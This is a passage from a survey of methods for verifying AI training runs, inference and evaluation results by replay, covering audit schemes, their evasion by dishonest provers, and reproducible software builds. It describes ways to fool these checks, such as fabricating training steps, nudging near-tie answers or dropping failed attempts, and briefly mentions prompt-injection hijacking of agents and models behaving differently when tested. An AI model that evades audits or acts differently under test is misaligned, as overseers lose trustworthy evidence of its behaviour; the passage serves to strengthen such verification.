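A real Verifier couldn't count on these savings, because Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the false steps to choose the sample sizes. They also timed all the audits on one honest run. The Prover supplies the numbers used to rank the steps, so it could report smooth losses and update sizes for the steps it falsified. A replay would expose these false reports, but they would keep the steps out of the group that the Verifier checks most. Drawing all steps with equal probability seems safer unless the Verifier has a good idea of how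 the Prover might cheat.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* lets the Verifier use a different type of chip and accepts the resulting drift. The Verifier reruns an interval to produce its own version of the final weights. It then runs the same batch through its own version and the Prover's, and compares the two gradients.

*OVIG*'s test should work better than Proof-of-Learning's distance for two reasons. First, training software often clips or scales the updates, which can make cheating harder to see in the weights than in the gradients. Second, a single distance can hide a change that affects only a few weights. *OVIG* instead sorts the differences by size and sets a limit at several percentiles. If a Prover's change strongly affects 3% of the weights, the total distance may barely increase, but the 98th percentile will rise sharply.

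To set the limits, someone trains honestly for a short time before the job begins and replays that training on several types of chip. The experiments used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. The limits are the largest differences between honest runs, multiplied by three for safety.

Honest training rarely failed the check. Even without the safety factor, at most 0.43% of honest steps exceeded the limits in tests of 3,000 steps each. Limits from one set-up also mostly worked in another. In the worst case, applying limits from a mathematics dataset to general instructions led to the rejection of 1.1% of honest intervals.

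The check caught every shortcut in the tests, such as dropping a tenth of each batch or secretly calculating in lower precision. In a harder test, a Prover that knew the limits tried to change particular predictions as much as possible without exceeding them. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, this attack worked 86% of the time without a check and never under *OVIG*.

For comparison, the same test used a distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Qwen3-4B.

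| Steps in each interval | Distance between weights | *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

The attack succeeded 86% of the time against a memorisation check modelled on Choi and colleagues' work, the same rate as with no check. The people proposing the alternative built these simplified versions of rival methods, so the exact figures may understate how well those methods work. But the trend with longer intervals is what we would expect if a looser limit makes it easier for a dishonest Prover to cheat.

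Long intervals between checkpoints save storage. For a run of a million steps, checkpoints at every step would take about 91 terabytes, while checkpoints every 2,000 steps take about 46 gigabytes. *OVIG* estimates that the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues would need over a thousand times as much.

The estimated computing overhead is 14.3% if a committee of five replays 5% of the intervals. This is surprisingly low, since five members each replaying 5% of a run would be expected to add about 25%. The overhead and storage figures are for a modelled run that trains only one part of one layer, about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters, with an optimizer that keeps no extra values. Training the whole model with AdamW would need far larger checkpoints.

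*OVIG* also does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored values, and it relies on most of the committee being honest. Like other sampled checks, it will usually miss a single false interval, so it uses a deposit to deter cheating. The estimated deposit was about $490 when the committee checked 5% of intervals and about $2,440 when it checked 1%.

### Adding spot checks to statistics

*SciCheck*, from November 2026, is for scientists who want to verify a colleague's training run. The Prover publishes a plan that fixes the data, model and settings, and the Verifier trains its own model under the same plan. Because the two models start from different random weights, the Verifier compares statistics about their gradients instead of their weights.

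One of these statistics measures how far the entries of the gradient agree in direction:

effective signal = (mean of the entries)² / mean of the squared entries

Suppose a Prover sabotages training by reversing the sign of a random fraction s of the entries. This leaves the squares unchanged but multiplies the mean by (1 − 2s), and so multiplies the effective signal by (1 − 2s)². Reversing 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. The Verifier rejects a run whose signal is below 40% of the Verifier's own, so it catches the 30% reversal but usually misses the 10% one.

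Statistics can't show that the training took place, because the Prover supplies them and can copy them from an honest stretch of training. In the experiments, no statistical detector could reliably tell such fabricated runs from honest ones. Given one of each, the detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

*SciCheck* therefore adds spot checks. The Prover commits to its checkpoints, and the Verifier reruns ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps. The researchers tested this in 2,700 training runs with three kinds of small model, of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters each. The Verifier rejected every run with reversed signs or corrupted data, since these affected every segment. It accepted 31–47% of runs in which the Prover had fabricated a tenth of the training, 2–4% of those with three tenths fabricated, and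 none with half fabricated. The sampling formula predicts roughly these rates, since ten draws all miss a fabricated tenth about 35% of the time.

The spot checks alone performed as well as the full system on two kinds of model and slightly better on the third, where the statistics led the Verifier to reject some honest runs.

The third kind, an image classifier, gave results that varied between honest reruns, so the Verifier had to accept large errors. *SciCheck* measures the error in a segment as a fraction of how far the weights moved during it, and the limit reached 84% in the worst case. One fabricated run passed even though the Verifier drew a segment in which the Prover had done only 35 of the 50 steps. The error was 58%, below that run's limit of 65%.

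Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model. The spot checks took less than 1.5 seconds, and most of the remaining time went to the Verifier's own training run. A Verifier could save much of this time by leaving out the statistics, but it would still need to do some honest training itself to set the tolerance.

The design also reveals the draws too early. To save storage, the Verifier draws segments after each pass through the data, so the Prover can delete the other checkpoints. But once the Verifier has made all ten draws, the Prover knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Xia and colleagues avoid this by drawing segments only after the Prover has sealed the whole run, so the Prover has to keep every checkpoint until then. The *SciCheck* experiments didn't test this weakness, because they fixed the draws at the start and had no working public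 ledger.

### A pretraining run that outsiders can replay

The experiments so far either adapted an existing model or trained a small one. Donaghy and colleagues pretrained a language model called Open-1B, meaning they trained it from random weights on a large body of text. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and software for checking any step.

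An auditor with one device has to reproduce a step that 48 chips carried out together. Training software usually divides the data in a way that depends on the number of chips, so a single chip would receive different batches. Donaghy and colleagues arranged all the text into one numbered sequence of passages, each 4,097 tokens long. The order of the sequence depends only on the seed and the dataset. With 48 chips, chip 0 takes passages 0, 48, 96 and so on, and chip 1 takes 1, 49, 97 and so on, so an auditor can work out which passages each chip received.

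This arrangement also helped during training. Engineering problems interrupted the run, and Gensyn completed it in seven segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and the company compared their hashes to confirm that the restarts had worked.

Donaghy and colleagues don't say how long it takes to audit a step, but it can be estimated from their speed measurements. A machine with eight H100 chips processed about 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, and most steps covered 4.7 million tokens. At an eighth of that speed, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay one step and 2.4 years to replay the whole run. A laptop would be much slower. An auditor who wants to check the 60th step after a checkpoint presumably has to replay all 60 steps, which would take a single H100 about 15 hours.

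The proposed solution is to share the work among many volunteers. The run has about 810 intervals between checkpoints, and an H100 would need about a day to audit each one. If someone assigned each interval once, 810 audits would cover the run. If volunteers chose intervals at random, covering the run would take about 5,900 audits on average, because many would be duplicates. Anyone relying on the result would also have to trust the volunteers' reports or repeat some of the audits.

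Open-1B shows that a developer can pretrain a model in a form that others can audit, but the paper gives no evidence of an independent audit and doesn't say how many steps outsiders have checked. Auditors also depend on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library, for the arithmetic on both sides of the comparison.

Auditability also affected the model's quality. Because training was slow and the budget was limited, Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on only a tenth as many tokens as were used for OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

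### How the experiments compare

The table lists the main set-up for each experiment. The costs aren't directly comparable, because some are for training and others are for checking.

| Experiment | Model and training | Type of check | Share replayed | Cost | What the Verifier must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | Image classifiers, from scratch | Tolerance on weights | Selected intervals | Frequent checkpoints (2.78 GB each for GPT-2) | Data, settings and checkpoints |
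| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, from scratch | Statistical test of memorisation | Little or none | Mainly running checkpoints on samples of the data | Data, settings and checkpoints |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 million parameters from scratch; 117 million fine-tuned | Exact, across three Nvidia chips | All | Training 20–40% longer; audit 30–70% longer; 20–96 MB of log per step | Data, settings, starting weights and rounding log |
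| Xia and colleagues | 1.5–14 billion parameters, LoRA fine-tuning | Exact, on matching chips | 6–46 draws from 100 steps, plus the steps leading up to them | Training 13–50% longer at 7 billion parameters | Model, checkpoints and sampled batches |
| *OVIG* | 25 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned | Tolerance on gradients | 5% of intervals, by each of five members | 14.3% more computation | Data, settings and sampled checkpoints |
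| *SciCheck* | 100,000–500,000 parameters, from scratch | Statistics, and tolerance on weights | 1.5–12% of steps | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | Data, gradient statistics and sampled checkpoints |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters, pretraining | Exact, across several makers' hardware | Any step an auditor chooses | Training 5–7 times slower | Everything, all of it public |

All these methods require the Prover to show the Verifier at least some training data, and most also require checkpoints, so none can be used to check a model while keeping it entirely secret.

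### The distance to frontier training

Open-1B is tiny even by the standards of current open models. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes a public run that was due to finish pretraining on December 1, 2026. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, and its training data contains 18 trillion tokens. The Marin run takes about 640 times as much computation as Open-1B's, by a rough estimate that multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of tokens.

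Exact replay becomes harder at that scale. A checkpoint in Open-1B's format takes 10 bytes per parameter, with two for the weight and eight for the optimizer's two values. A checkpoint is therefore about 16 gigabytes for Open-1B and 5.4 terabytes for a model with 535 billion parameters. Saving 810 checkpoints of the larger model would take about 4.3 petabytes. A volunteer with one chip couldn't hold even one of them in memory, so auditing a single step would probably require a cluster or slowly moving pieces of the model to and from disk.

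None of the exact replays involved a mixture-of-experts model either, and rounding differences can have larger effects in these models. A fivefold slowdown would also be much harder to accept for a run on thousands of chips than for one on 48. ReplayAudit's smaller overhead is more encouraging, but Xia and colleagues measured it on runs of at most a few hundred steps that each adjusted only a small set of extra weights.

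Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at a task, differs even more from what these experiments replayed. Developers use it to train models to reason and to act as agents. According to *RL Post-Training on Macs*, the company Pluralis' account of one such run, generating the attempts takes most of the training time, often more than 90%.

A Verifier could treat the recorded attempts as ordinary training data and replay only the weight updates. This would take little compute, but it would leave most of the run's computation unchecked, and a Prover could insert text that the model never wrote. To rule out inserted text, the Verifier also has to check that the model produced each attempt, which requires repeatable inference with the exact weights in use when the attempt was generated.

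In the run that Pluralis describes, the model had to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of research papers. Several Macs generated the attempts while a single Nvidia B200 chip on another continent updated the weights. To replay the run, a Verifier would need a transcript that records which Mac produced each attempt, which version of the weights that Mac had at the time, and what every search returned.

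## Experiments that check model outputs and evaluation results

To replay the training of a model that learns from its own attempts, a Verifier has to check that the model really produced those attempts. Anyone who relies on a developer's test results likewise has to check that the model really produced the outputs that were scored.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of 500 dangerous requests. The report makes three claims: that this model produced the answers, that 98% of them were refusals, and that the model will refuse about as often when people use it. With good records, replay can show whether the first two claims are true, but not the third, because a faithful rerun gives the same score even if the test poorly predicts how the model behaves in use.

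### Replaying text that a model picked at random

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, but a Verifier that has the seed can repeat the choices.

As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain in *DiFR* (2025), vLLM and most other modern inference programs work like this. The model gives every possible next token a score. The program uses the seed to generate a random number for each token, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the score. It then picks the token with the highest total. Here is an example with three possible tokens and a temperature of 1:

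| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| fish | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The program picks "dog". A Verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers and also picks "dog", even if rounding changes the score from 1.5 to 1.499. At a temperature of zero, the random numbers would have no effect and the program would pick "cat".

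The Prover also has to record the sampling method, because programs use the seed in different ways. Some give each token a part of the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to its probability, then draw a single number from that interval and pick the token whose part contains it.

To save time, a Verifier usually runs the model over the finished answer instead of generating it again, and this shortcut often requires a tolerance check.

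### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the model's activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for customers who rent an open model from a company that might secretly run a cheaper version. The company, called the Prover, sends a fingerprint of the model's activations, which are the numbers the model calculates while producing an answer.

For every 32 new tokens, the Prover takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, which often result from two larger numbers nearly cancelling out.

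Recording each value's position would take more space than the value itself, so TOPLOC records a curve that passes through every value at its position. Suppose there are two values, 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7. The line y = 2x + 4 passes through both, so the Prover sends only 2 and 4. The Verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model. If its largest values are also at positions 3 and 7, the line gives 10 and 18, which the Verifier compares with its own values. If its largest values are at positions 2 and 9, the line gives 8 and 22, which probably won't match.

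With 128 values, the curve takes up 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B over 32 tokens.

Ong and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 prompts. The check accepted every honest output and rejected every output from a different model. It also caught hidden instructions, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement, and raised no false alarms when the Prover and Verifier used different chips or attention software.

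These results are slightly less impressive than they sound, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors in their own tests. The limits still leave a margin, since the Verifier allows up to 90 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size, and honest reruns differed in at most 28. Ong and colleagues expected 8-bit arithmetic to be harder to tell from 16-bit, and thought that telling them apart might only work reliably if both parties used the same set-up.

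A more basic problem is that the fingerprint shows only that somebody ran the right model over the text. A Prover could write the answers with a small model, or by hand, and then run the real model over them once to get genuine fingerprints. This is still cheaper than generating the text with the real model, so a company could do it to save money. A developer could also do it to get a better safety score, which would make the check useless for that purpose.

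### DiFR: comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, addresses this problem by checking the choice of tokens. The Verifier uses the Prover's seed to work out which token it would have picked itself, then measures how far the Prover's token scored below that one. If the Prover's token is "cat" in the example above, the gap is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. If it is "fish", the gap is 2.5. Rounding often explains a tiny gap, but it does not explain a gap of 2.5.

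The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs. It needs many tokens because even a compressed model often picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. The only extra thing the Prover has to send is the seed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models in nine set-ups each, with about a million tokens per set-up. They required the check to wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest batches. For two 8-billion-parameter models, detecting weights compressed to 4 bits or a wrong seed took 100–500 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as compressing the values that the model stores for earlier tokens to 8 bits, took 1,000–5,000 tokens.

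The third model, a mixture of experts called Qwen3-30B-A3B, was harder to check. The standard version of the check could reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the Prover and Verifier used the same chip and software, but not when the honest runs came from a mix of chips. Running this model in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM produced gaps about as large as the 8-bit compression did, so Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main baseline. Someone has to decide which differences count as honest, and a Prover would have reason to argue for including more of them.

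Sharing the seed makes cheating much harder. Without the seed, a Verifier can only measure how likely the text is under the real model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this simpler check by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until the average likelihood matched. The check's detection rate fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model.

Their other method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations as TOPLOC does, but compresses them into a few numbers, each a random combination of the activations. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. To detect the 8-bit compression on Llama 3.1 8B with near-perfect accuracy, it needed 0.3 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.6. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on mismatched chips, the figures were 7 and 32 bytes. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR doesn't show that the model wrote the text.

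### When a tolerance is good enough

Cankaya's experiments show that a model's run can be reproduced exactly when the two sides' chips match. The earlier *IMMACULATE* (2026), which also uses a tolerance check, calls exact reproduction infeasible.

| Method | What the Prover must supply | Tokens needed to detect 4-bit weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Seed, batch size and full set-up | Usually one, if the record includes exact scores | Honest runs fail if the conditions differ |
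| Token-DiFR | Seed and settings | About 300 | Can miss small or rare changes |
| Activation-DiFR | Fingerprints | 2 | Doesn't show who wrote the text |
| TOPLOC | Fingerprints | A few | Doesn't show who wrote the text |

A tolerance check works well for a customer who wants to know whether a company is serving a compressed model, because compression affects every answer. Karvonen and colleagues mention one test of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool use was only 61–72% similar to a reference version's.

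Evaluations are a harder case because one token can decide a score. Suppose a model gives almost equal probability to "B" and "C" on a multiple-choice question, and "C" is correct. A Prover could change "B" to "C", and the small difference in probability would look like rounding error. By doing this on every near tie, the Prover could raise the model's score by a point or two without failing the check. Exact replay would catch every such change in the answers the Verifier checked.

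### From answers to a score

Once both sides agree on the answers, checking the score calculation takes little compute. The Verifier can run the scoring program on the recorded text without the model, but the program must be exactly the same one used for the original score.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored them with three programs that looked for the final answer in different ways. The same text scored 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The limit on answer length mattered even more. With a limit of eight tokens, the model almost never reached an answer and scored 0.08%, while with 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%.

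Different formulas can also change a ranking. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) applied several documented ways of counting successful attacks to the same AgentDojo results. Under one formula, attackers succeeded less often against Gemini 2.0 than against GPT-4o-mini (20.8% against 27.2%), but under another they succeeded more often (32.0% against 19.7%). Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both. A replay could confirm all of these figures, so the Prover should commit to a formula before seeing the results.

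Many published results lack the records needed to replay them. Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection that the UK AI Security Institute helped create, and could reconstruct past claims for only 14. The other 110 lacked something needed for this, such as the original answers, a grading model's decisions, or a reliable link between the records and the claim. Much of the code still ran, but running it with today's models would produce a new result rather than check the old one.

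### Replaying an agent's run

An agent takes many steps, and each one can depend on what a tool returned. Imagine a developer that tests an email assistant on 50 tasks. In each task, one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's password. The developer claims that the agent ignored the instruction all 50 times. To make this checkable, it would need to record:

- the hash of the model's weights, the software and chip it ran on, and the batch sizes
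- the system prompt, the task, and the full text the model received before each step
- the definition of every tool, every call with its arguments, and the exact reply
- the starting contents of the inbox, and the time at each step, since an agent that can read the date may act differently on another day
- the seeds, sampling settings and length limits
- the version of the grader, plus its prompt, weights and seed if it is a model
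- every attempt, including crashes and retries

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a testing program that logs most of the text and tool activity on this list. It also records the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports, because the two may not match.

To check one task, the Verifier gives the model the recorded text for the first step and confirms that the model makes the recorded tool call. It then supplies the tool's recorded reply and checks the next step, continuing until it can run the grader. Since the record contains the text for every step, the Verifier can check the steps in parallel. It should also rerun the tools where it can, because the Prover could have invented their replies.

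In some systems, "replay" means something weaker than running the model again. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a program saves the model's and tools' replies and serves them from the log during a rerun. The rerun is repeatable and useful for debugging, but it can't show that the model gave those replies, because it doesn't run the model again.

The two sides also need to agree on what has to match. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents on made-up financial cases. On 50 data-handling cases with three runs each, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision every time in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a trade had a negative price. All three runs quarantined the record, but only one called the tool for alerting a human, a difference that comparing final decisions would miss.

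Khatchadourian's logs also show that records can easily be wrong. When the program couldn't find a decision in the agent's answer, it logged a default without marking it as one. The logs also gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests hadn't set a temperature.

If an agent hands work to other agents, the Verifier needs a record of each agent. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* includes a proof that one agent whose work nobody can verify invalidates the check for every agent after it.

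### The missing attempt

Suppose the email assistant forwards the password in 5% of runs. The chance of 50 clean runs in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. But if the developer reruns each failed task with a new seed and keeps only the successful attempt, it can expect to reach a perfect score with two or three extra runs. It then submits 50 genuine records. Every step replays exactly and the grader gives the same result, so the claim that the agent never forwarded the password appears to be correct.

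Hashing and signing records can't reveal that a Prover left out a failed run, because nothing in the remaining records is false. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by showing that the remaining records are the same as they would be if the run had never happened, so no check of them can tell the two cases apart. *MemStrata* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own signed test results and recommends that outside testers publish all failures.

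In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, to the records of a coding agent called aider. They then made aider falsify its record in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or adding a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 falsified records passed the hash-chain check. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

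Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second log outside the agent program, where the program exchanged messages with the model. In a test whose rules they fixed in advance, comparing the two logs caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. But the second log covers only runs that pass through it, so a developer with its own weights and chips could make the extra attempts on another machine.

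It may be better to make extra attempts useless. The developer could commit to the weights, prompts, tools and grader, and the Verifier would then draw one seed for each task. If inference is exactly repeatable and the simulated inbox always gives the same reply to the same request, a second attempt gives the same result as the first. The developer could still practise on other seeds, but it couldn't choose the ones used in the evaluation. This wouldn't work for an agent that uses the live web, because the pages might change between attempts.

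### Tang's proposal for public replay

In August 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed making the safety tests of new AI models publicly replayable. Developers publish the results of these tests in documents called system cards. Tang pointed out that even when an inspector's tools are open source, outsiders currently can't confirm that the inspector used those tools or that the transcripts are complete. They also can't tell whether the "Model 4.5" they use today is the same model they used yesterday.

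The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash of each released version in the model's name, and makes that version replayable under deterministic inference.
2. It runs the system-card tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can attest which code it ran. This produces a permanent record with complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. It places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a time for releasing it, for example once public models are already more capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and replay the transcripts.

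Until then, Tang suggests, cryptographic proofs could show that the hidden model produced particular outputs.

This scheme would fix many of the problems with current records, though nobody has yet tried all of it. The sealed environment can show that a transcript is complete, but not that the developer ran the test only once, so the rules would still need to specify the random seeds or require the developer to report every attempt. The public might also have to wait years for the release, and by then most people would have stopped using the model.

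### Services that customers can't replay

A customer of a hosted service usually lacks the weights and often can't control the sampling. In Suzuki's test, eight services rejected a temperature of zero, and four from Google accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. The remaining two both ran Claude Haiku 4.5. Over five runs, the full output varied for 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service but for only two through Amazon's. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature and two other sampling settings as no longer supported in that model.

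Suzuki also found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent labels within each of two days, but its labels for one or two prompts changed overnight, which a one-day test would have missed. The model's name stayed the same. Google might have changed the model, the software or the chips, and a customer can't tell which.

Token-DiFR works at temperature zero without a shared seed, so customers of services that apply this setting can already spot-check open models. A dishonest company could evade these checks by running the real model only for requests at temperature zero, because checking requests at higher temperatures requires the seed.

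If the company removes these settings from the public service, it could still make replay possible by recording the seed and settings for each request and giving them to an auditor who has access to the weights. But customers would then have to rely on the auditor, because they couldn't do the check themselves.

### What a replayed score says about behaviour in use

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) opposes making deterministic inference the goal. A language model can give many answers to a prompt, each with its own probability. The paper argues that testing only one answer hides this range and makes models look safer than they are, because rare harmful answers show up only in repeated samples and when the prompt is reworded.

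This is a good argument against testing a model only once at a temperature of zero. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, its most likely answer may be harmless, and testing only that answer would find nothing wrong, however often someone repeated the test. But exact replay doesn't require a temperature of zero. A developer could run the prompt with 300 different seeds, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, and a Verifier could replay any of those runs exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging and some scientific audits.

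A larger sample shows more accurately how the model behaves on the test prompts, but real users will ask other things. A model may also act differently if it can tell it is being tested, and the replay will reproduce its test behaviour.

A measurement can be unreliable even when its records are good. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports two studies that used language models as observers. The researchers hashed every request and response and found no fault in the logs, but both studies failed reliability tests with thresholds fixed in advance.

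Zhao describes a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations, where the task is to flag those that give an agent more access than it needs. A rerun reproduced the full output byte for byte, including an overall score of 0.654 out of 1 for one set of rules. However, that score averages over six sources of data, on which the rules scored from 0.411 to 0.961, and flagging every configuration would have scored 0.601. On one source, a rule that looked only at the order in which a configuration listed its items got a perfect score because of how the dataset was built. A company choosing a security tool would learn very little from that perfect score, even though anyone can reproduce it.

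## Reproducible software and deterministic AI systems in use

Outsiders already check free software by repeating a computation and comparing hashes. Anyone can read a free program's source code, but most people install a compiled version. An attacker who controls the machine that compiles it could add malicious code that isn't in the source. With a reproducible build, compiling the same source always produces an identical file, so independent parties can compile the program themselves and compare the hash of their result with the hash of the file that users download.

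### How far reproducible builds have come

In May 2026, Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, began blocking new packages that its rebuilding service can't reproduce, as well as existing packages that stop being reproducible (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026). By then, the service had reproduced over 98% of the next release on every type of processor, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

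Paul Gevers (2026), of the release team, added that some packages would need exceptions. Gevers also argued that what matters to users is whether someone can reproduce the files they install, not whether a build passes a stress test. The service therefore tries to recreate the original build's conditions from a record of them. Similarly, in Cankaya's method for checking inference, the Verifier recreates the Prover's batch size and software.

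Some rebuilders are independent of the distributor. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2024) set one up for Arch Linux and describe it in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*.

Other collections of software vary widely. Solarin studied 2,000 code repositories with instructions for building a Docker image, which bundles a program with what it needs to run. Only 56% produced an image at all, according to a February summary by Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work. Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, and the project's July report covers their study (Reproducible Builds, 2026). The figure for IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, comes from the project's June report (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

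| Software | Share that outsiders or rebuilding services could reproduce exactly |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release | Over 98% |
| Nix, a collection of over 80,000 packages | Over 90% |
| IzzyOnDroid | 67% |
| PyPI | 15% or 19%, depending on the rebuilding tool |
| Docker images that could be built | 3%, or 21% after changes to the build set-up |

Reaching the high figures took years of work. Debian's volunteers are still finding packages that include the build date or vary with the time zone.

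Software can also stop being reproducible over time. Nanni and colleagues, whose study is in the July report, tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the distributor F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible when it published them. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical, so they reproduced about 78% overall. Most of the failed builds needed other software that was no longer available. A Verifier that replays an AI run years later could have the same trouble finding old drivers and chips.

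### What the rebuilds have caught

Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in August that a loss of reproducibility had exposed a problem with the security policies of AppArmor, which restricts what programs on a computer may do. The February and July 2026 reports list many bugs but no attacks exposed by a rebuild. The risk of such exposure may deter attackers from targeting build servers, or these attacks may be rare anyway.

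The best-known recent attack got past these checks. In March 2024, the developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression program used throughout Linux. A maintainer calling himself Jia Tan had inserted it over three years. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) credits the discovery to Freund's diligence and maybe luck.

Recompiling the published release would have reproduced the backdoor, because the attacker controlled the source. But part of the attack was in the release archive and not in the public code repository, so comparing builds from the two could have exposed it. Debaudit, a newer service described in a project report reposted by longform.social, checks Debian's source packages before anyone compiles them. The equivalent for AI would be to check where the training data came from before replaying the training.

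A distributor can also make software harder to verify. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. A company that hosts another developer's model could similarly prevent customers from comparing the model they are using with the one the developer released.

### From compiling to training

In June 2026, Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposed applying reproducible builds to AI, including future systems that improve themselves. The proposal has seven requirements:

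1. List every input, including the exact training data, the settings and the optimizer's state at each checkpoint.
2. Make training deterministic, or specify how large a difference is acceptable and which statistical test will decide.
3. Specify the hardware and software, or supply libraries that remove the differences between machines.
4. Set up independent bodies that rerun models and publish hashes of the results.
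5. Keep a signed log of every change that a system makes to itself.
6. Ensure that the system is still reproducible after each change.
7. Keep all this affordable.

Hatta describes the sixth as a research target, since no existing design clearly meets it.

The comparison with compiling is weakest on the computing power required. An ordinary computer can compile most programs, but replaying all of Open-1B's training would take a single H100 chip about 2.4 years, and Open-1B is a small model. Hatta accepts that requiring a full rebuild of a trillion-parameter model would be unrealistic for most organisations, and suggests starting with small models and letting third parties rebuild samples of larger runs. Unlike a full rebuild of a program, which checks every byte, a sample can miss the few training steps that matter.

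Another difference is that the source code of free software is public, whereas a training dataset may contain personal or copyrighted material that the developer can't pass on. The Open Source AI Definition, a 2024 standard, therefore requires only enough information to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Hatta points out that equivalent data won't produce identical weights.

Deciding whether a near match is good enough is also harder for trained models than for software packages. Dietrich and colleagues built a tool that applies explicit rules to decide when two different Python packages are equivalent. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source, it accepted 60% of those produced by one rebuilding tool and 79% of those produced by the other. A rounding difference early in training can spread to most of a model's weights, and nobody has comparable rules for deciding which of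 those changes are harmless.

Even a perfect match is less informative for a model than for an ordinary program. A programmer can read a program's source code to find out what it does, and a matching rebuild shows that the installed file came from that source. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data and code. Hatta concludes that an audit has to check the procedure instead, by confirming that the stated inputs produce the stated model.

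### Why AI developers want repeatable runs

One of the main reasons AI developers themselves want repeatable computations comes from reinforcement learning, where they usually use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to update its weights. The two programs may round numbers differently, even with the same weights.

Suppose the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.13. The training method uses the ratio of these numbers to measure how much the model has changed since it generated the token. Here the ratio is 1.3 even though the model hasn't changed. Many methods ignore tokens whose ratio is too far from 1, so these mismatches can waste much of the data.

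*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites a run by the company Fireworks in which the training method discarded about 45% of tokens and the model's reward collapsed around step 20. In a run where the training and inference programs matched to the last bit, no tokens were discarded and training remained stable. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports lower rewards when the two programs used different kernels.

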